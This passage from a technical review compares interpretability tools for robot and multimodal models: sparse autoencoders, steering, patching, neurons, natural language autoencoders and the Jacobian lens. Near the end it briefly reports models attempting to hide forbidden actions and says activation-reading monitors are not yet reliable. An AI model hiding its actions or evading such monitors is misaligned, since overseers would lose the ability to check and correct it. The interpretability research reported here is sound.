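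Swann and colleagues also fitted a separate classifier for DROID. A feature that fires once in half of the episodes, with the same peak and duration as before, would score 0.28 on the LIBERO classifier and 0.60 on the DROID one. Some of the difference between the two datasets may therefore come from the classifiers. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measures and three others to compare features across more kinds of robot model.

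### What steering changed

Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 in simulation with two general features from layer 5 of PaliGemma. One normally fires when the hand is above an object and about to grasp it. When they added its direction at every position, the robot moved to the object and hovered without picking it up. The other fires while the robot carries an object to its destination. When they added that feature's direction, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Each feature had its effect in three tasks.

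These results fit the features' names well. They seem to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that single PaliGemma features hardly matter, but both can be true because ablation and steering test different things. The dictionaries also differ, because Swann and colleagues trained theirs on averages over all positions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replacing π0.5's vectors with averaged reconstructions at layers 0 to 12 of PaliGemma reduced success to zero. Steering keeps the original vectors, so this doesn't invalidate the steering results. Swann and colleagues caution that many features with a clear meaning had weak or unpredictable effects.

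Steering can also change how a robot performs a task without making it fail. Jin and colleagues increased the activation of single features in π0.5's action expert by 50% and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. The best features in two tasks raised the lift by 6.1 and 7.2 cm, and every attempt succeeded. However, one of these two features had been chosen at random, so finding it didn't require the event score.

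Jin and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real robot arm, asking it to approach either red or yellow chips. When they suppressed selected features at the action expert's last layer, the hand ended up farther from the requested colour. Effects at earlier layers were noisier. The researchers kept the edits small because strong ones could cause large, dangerous movements. The results show that the features affect the approach to the chips, but not that they can reliably direct the robot to the other colour.

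Other methods have affected which object a robot chooses. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Swann and colleagues later used features to steer which object a real robot picked when it had no instruction. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used linear directions instead of a dictionary to change both the grasp and the chosen object on real hardware.

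### Replaying one task during another

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* uses activation patching over whole episodes to find out which part of a model controls the movement. The researchers recorded π0.5's internal vectors during one task. Then, while the robot worked on another task in a different scene, they substituted the recorded vectors at all 50 action positions in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert. The robot's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The paper concludes that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates and doesn't adapt them to the scene.

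This result is weak evidence of how π0.5 normally works. Layer 17 is the expert's last layer, so only the output step remains after the swap. As in the blue banana experiments, replacing every position should largely reproduce the recorded run. The same limitation applies to a test on a real UR10e arm, in which the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm and replayed the recorded vectors. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, as it would have if someone had replayed the motor commands. Without the replayed vectors, the arm went to the object's new position.

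Tests of unedited models are better evidence that the models memorise positions. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes familiar scenes, slightly moving the objects reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to at most 38%.

The paper also compares injections into the two parts of SmolVLA, the vision-language part and the action expert. Its first version reported that injections into the expert displaced behaviour about twice as much as injections into the vision-language part. In the revised version, the robot followed the injected task about three times as often after injections into the expert (78.6% of episodes) as after injections into the vision-language part (25.6%). Injecting into the expert made the arm reach for the wrong place, while injecting into the vision-language part usually made it stall.

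Both ratios come from SmolVLA alone, although the other models with a separate action network show a similar division in other tests. The expert is also closer to the output, so we would expect changes there to affect the movement more directly, regardless of which part of the model determines the goal. A larger displacement is therefore weak evidence that the expert determines the goal.

### Where the goal takes effect

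A better test of the vision-language part is whether changing it can make the robot pursue a particular goal. The researchers placed π0.5 in scenes with several possible goals and replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. The robot completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 when it had the real instruction. They then added one direction, computed from the difference between the real instruction and the filler, at the instruction's positions in layer 2 of PaliGemma. This raised the number of successful episodes to 113. Only 6 succeeded with a random direction of the same size, and 2 with a direction for another task.

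This is good evidence that π0.5 uses information in its vision-language part about the goal. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, though not in OpenVLA-OFT. But the direction came from episodes with the real instruction in the same scene, so the experiment shows that the edit can restore a missing goal, but not that it could override a different instruction.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In π0.5, edits at the instruction's positions worked at layers 2 and 5 but had no effect at layers 9 and 13 in a pilot study. Yet a classifier identified the goal from PaliGemma's vectors most accurately at layer 13 (76.4%, compared with 56.4% at layer 0). One likely reason edits fail at layer 13 is that the action expert reads from every layer of PaliGemma, so it has already received the goal from earlier layers.

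The goal can also be read from the expert, but the evidence that the expert uses it is weak. Twenty of the 1,024 coordinates at layer 17 helped distinguish four tasks with 71.9% accuracy. Replacing their values with those from another task left success at 100% in three of five task pairs. The paper's interpretation is that this suggests goals and movements occupy separate parts of the vector. However, replacing 15 coordinates linked to movement had equally little effect, so both sets may have been too small to matter.

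This evidence doesn't let us assign π0.5's decision to one component. An early edit in PaliGemma can determine which task the robot performs, and a late edit in the expert can determine how the arm moves. Injecting another task's vectors into the expert one layer at a time, in a scene where both tasks are possible, would show how early the expert's state fixes the goal. That result would apply only to one plan of 50 movements. After carrying out part of that plan, the robot takes new pictures and the model generates a new plan, so information that arrives too late to change one plan can still change the next.

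## Whether a sparse autoencoder is the right tool

The clearest robot result, restoring π0.5's goal with a single direction, didn't need a sparse autoencoder. The patching experiments on blue bananas and the tests of when LLaVA stops using its image tokens didn't need one either. Training a sparse autoencoder and labeling its features takes extra work, so it should offer something that probes, difference-in-means vectors and activation patching don't.

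### What a dictionary adds

The main advantage of a sparse autoencoder is that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Probes and difference-in-means vectors require labelled examples, so the researcher must already have the concept in mind. When LLaVA-NeXT described a person with a walking frame as sitting, Lim and colleagues found chair features active on the frame. Few people would have thought to train a probe for chairs to explain that description.

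Each feature also has a direction, so a researcher can test a guess about what the feature does, as Lim and colleagues did by switching off the chair features.

A dictionary can also serve several projects. Rajaram and colleagues trained dictionaries to study how LLaVA represents images, and Hasanov and colleagues later searched them for features of declining to answer. They found some, though at moderate strengths, steering the raw activations worked about as well as steering with the features.

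### Two dictionaries for one model

If features were the model's own units, training a dictionary twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this on text models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), changing only the random starting weights between runs. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity.

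Suppose, for example, that a model represents three equally common concepts in perpendicular directions, and the dictionary has room for only two features. It can learn two of the concepts and miss the third. The starting weights determine which concept it misses, because the loss is the same in each case. A dictionary with spare room has a similar problem, because one run might split "dog" by breed and another by pose. The training data matters too, and Rajaram and colleagues cite earlier work in which the learned features depended heavily on the dataset.

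Evidence from an intervention doesn't depend on whether the feature would turn up again in a newly trained dictionary. If subtracting a direction changes the answer, and matched controls don't, the model uses something along that direction. Instability does undermine claims about the full list of features. A missing feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, and a count such as "132 multimodal features" depends on the dictionary as much as on the model. Hasanov and colleagues repeated their search for abstention features with three random seeds, but they searched the same dictionaries each time. Training new dictionaries would be a harder test of stability.

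### Clinical features in MAIRA-2

Radiology is a demanding test of the method because errors can harm patients. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. MAIRA-2 can take a frontal image, a side view, an image from an earlier visit and the earlier report. Each image becomes 1,369 tokens, more than twice as many as in LLaVA 1.5. The language model has 32 layers and seven billion parameters. Its developers trained the language model and the adapter on 511,000 examples from 226,000 patients.

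The researchers trained a Matryoshka dictionary, the nested kind described in the first section, and used automated labelling to name its features. They found features for medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes, for conditions such as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, and for changes since an earlier scan. Results like this support using dictionaries, because nobody had to label a set of X-rays for each concept first.

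Steering was less convincing. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* describes "mixed success" in controlling the generated reports. One possible reason is that a feature named "pacemaker" may respond to the device in the image, to the word in an earlier report, or to the model being about to write the word, and some of these may have little influence on the next sentence. A feature for change since the last scan may be harder still to steer with, because the right wording depends on what changed.

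Such features are defensible as detectors, as are the many CLIP features that couldn't be steered. But a hospital that wants to know why the model reported a pacemaker needs to know which evidence the model used, and a detector alone can't show that. Researchers may be able to pick better candidates in advance. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

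### Neurons already have directions

The feed-forward step in each layer contains many small units called neurons. Each computes an activation from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that activation. With *a* for the activations and *w* for the vectors, the step's output is

f = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

This has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, a sum of directions multiplied by activations. A researcher can therefore remove or strengthen a neuron much as they would a feature. The sum is also exact, so there is no reconstruction error to add back, and it requires no extra training. Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. If neurons don't mix them, there is much less reason to train a second network.

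Rajaram and colleagues made the most direct comparison of sparse autoencoder features and neurons in a multimodal model, LLaVA-NeXT. Expert raters saw image and text examples separately, drawn from across each unit's activation range. They described what the unit responded to or marked it as uninterpretable, then said whether the image and text descriptions matched. Features were only slightly more interpretable than neurons, and both did well at all five layers tested. In later layers, more features and neurons responded to the same concept in images and text. The study sampled only about 25 features per layer. If 80% of them were interpretable, chance alone would move that figure by about 8 percentage points, so a slight advantage at one layer is weak evidence that features are more interpretable. Far more neurons than features responded only to text, and neurons were also a poorer dictionary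 for reconstructing steering vectors.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader case for neurons. It argues that the field misread its early examples of mixed neurons, including the one for cat faces and car fronts. The vision evidence concerns InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and found 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

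Cammarata also offers an explanation, called recursive generalisation, for many neurons that look mixed. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated text. In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's range) had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. This is a weakness, because a loose enough definition would make almost any neuron appear to have only one.

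A follow-up study from November relies less on such judgements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on text. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the work falls to strong activations. The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested what the descriptions could predict:

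- Whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- How strongly it would fire on each token. Putting the simulated high activations into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- What would excite it most. The agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

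The 95% figure is the least impressive of these because even an overly broad description, such as "US states", would separate a Colorado neuron's passages from random text. The simulation is a better test because it has to reproduce the neuron's contribution to the output.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons in language models add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this does not show that each neuron has only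 one meaning.

Neurons also did fairly well in practical tests on text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that chosen neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search.

### What neurons leave out

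There is still a strong argument for dictionaries, because a neuron describes something that one layer adds to the residual stream, while a dictionary describes the whole running sum at a chosen point. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack concepts into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors reasons that the stream needs compression much more, and that packing concepts everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, a dictionary for the stream is still needed even when the neurons are clean.

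The difference matters more in a multimodal model. A probe can read the object's class from the image tokens as they enter LLaVA's language model, before any of that model's neurons have added anything. At the answer position, attention copies in much of the evidence, which also bypasses the neurons of that step. A list of active neurons would miss both contributions. CLIP's neurons might describe the image tokens' contribution, but only before the adapter transforms the vectors.

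The earlier comparisons on CLIP involve a different kind of neuron, so they add less support for dictionaries than they appear to. The sizes that Joseph and colleagues give imply 768 "neurons", the number of coordinates in the residual stream, so they evidently tested those coordinates rather than the feed-forward units that Cammarata describes. Pach and colleagues probably did the same. Nobody expects the coordinates to correspond to concepts. A fair test on images would compare features with feed-forward neurons in the same vision encoder, matched for number and strength of activation.

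Researchers haven't settled the question for text either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still assumed that each neuron contributes to several features. It also describes a problem that would remain even with a perfect dictionary. Because features share a small space, two that never fire together can still appear strongly connected, which makes it hard to read the model's computation from its weights.

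Both approaches depend on the data used to describe the units. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) responds to Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* by recalling that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate problems in untested situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations, and so may a feature label based on ordinary photographs.

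### Descriptions in sentences

A list of features can be hard to read even when every label is right. If "cup", "hand" and "table" are all active, the list doesn't say what the cup is resting on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list with a written description. Their method uses two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbaliser turns an internal vector *h* into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector *ĥ*. Training reduces the average of

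‖h − ĥ‖²

so the description has to contain enough information to rebuild the vector. Before this training, the researchers teach both models to work with summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each vector. Otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense.

The resulting description can express relations and doubts that no single feature has a label for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in another language.

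A description can also provide a direction for steering. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet with a line that would naturally end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's vector. At sufficient strength, about half the attempts succeeded, though some completions were odd.

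The descriptions are fluent, which makes them easy to trust too much. They sometimes include false details, such as a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty, and they account for just 60 to 80% of the variance in the vectors. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises a more serious doubt. It reports that when a version for Qwen2.5-7B was initially trained on only implausible statements, the final model rebuilt vectors nearly as well as usual, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The verbaliser and the reconstructor can evidently share a code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings.

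The method's training vectors and case studies all come from text, so it is untested on image tokens. A photograph in LLaVA would need 576 separate descriptions, one for each image token, whereas a dictionary needs only one small calculation per token. The method also works at a middle-to-late layer, and by then LLaVA-NeXT seems to have already extracted the information it uses about an object's class from the image tokens. The text positions would be a better place to start.

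### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a simpler tool for reading a model's representations, called the Jacobian lens. It improves on the logit lens, which assumes that a middle layer encodes words in the same way as the last layer. Suppose layer 10 represents "blue" as (0, 1), later layers swap the two coordinates, and the output matrix reads "blue" from the first coordinate. The logit lens would give "blue" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens would apply the swap first, giving (1, 0) and a score of 1.

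A real model's later layers do something different on each prompt, so the lens uses an average. For a thousand prompts, the researchers measured how a small change in a layer's vector would change the final vectors at the same position and at later ones. Averaging these effects gives a matrix *J* for each layer, and the lens reads a vector *h* as

scores = W · norm(Jh)

where *W* is the model's output matrix and norm is the usual rescaling before it. The highest scores belong to the words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

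This is also a kind of dictionary, with one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's directions, each one comes with a name and an average effect on the output. The paper argues that these directions work like a shared workspace, where a model keeps a few concepts available for reasoning and reporting. Suppressing them leaves the model's writing fluent but impairs its more complex reasoning.

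The lens can miss a concept that has no single-token name, such as "left of". Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. This version groups similar vectors, computes a separate matrix for each group and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings.

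There is very little evidence on how well the lens works on images. In one illustration in the paper, it shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an image of a face, but one example can't establish how reliable the lens is. The lens should in principle suit image tokens better than the logit lens does, because it counts effects on later positions, and image tokens affect the output only through those positions. The blue banana would be a good first test. One could look for "blue" and "yellow" at the image tokens and the answer position in each layer, then swap the two directions and see whether the answer changes to match.

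### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known advocate of breaking models into features. On 3 December 2026, it announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to explain networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

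One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are solving more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Another is that investigators now have real incidents to examine, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and they want to know what the model was representing when it acted. A third is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

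A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had similarly turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by results (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

These decisions are weak evidence against dictionaries for images because the teams were choosing work for the safety of large language models, where the urgent questions concern hidden reasoning and intentions. Finding which part of an X-ray influenced a report is a different problem, and the newer readers have not yet been shown to solve it.

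### A tool for each task

| Task | Best-supported tool | Evidence from images |
|---|---|---|
| Find unexpected concepts in a picture's internal vectors | Sparse autoencoder | Yes |
| Check whether a chosen concept is represented | Linear probe | Yes |
| Steer towards a concept with labelled examples | Difference-in-means vector | Yes |
| Find where an answer forms | Activation patching | Yes |
| Describe what a feed-forward step adds | Neurons | Some, mostly from image classifiers |
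| Suggest what a model is reasoning about | Natural language autoencoder | None yet |
| See which words a model is ready to say | Jacobian lens | One illustration |

For steering, Pach and colleagues found that single features changed the concept about as often as difference-in-means vectors and did less damage to the rest of the answer, so a feature is the slightly better choice if the dictionary contains a suitable one. For finding unexpected concepts, neurons are the strongest alternative to a sparse autoencoder, and they require no extra training. Rajaram and colleagues' raters found neurons nearly as easy to interpret as features, so anyone planning to train a new dictionary for a vision encoder should look at its feed-forward neurons first.
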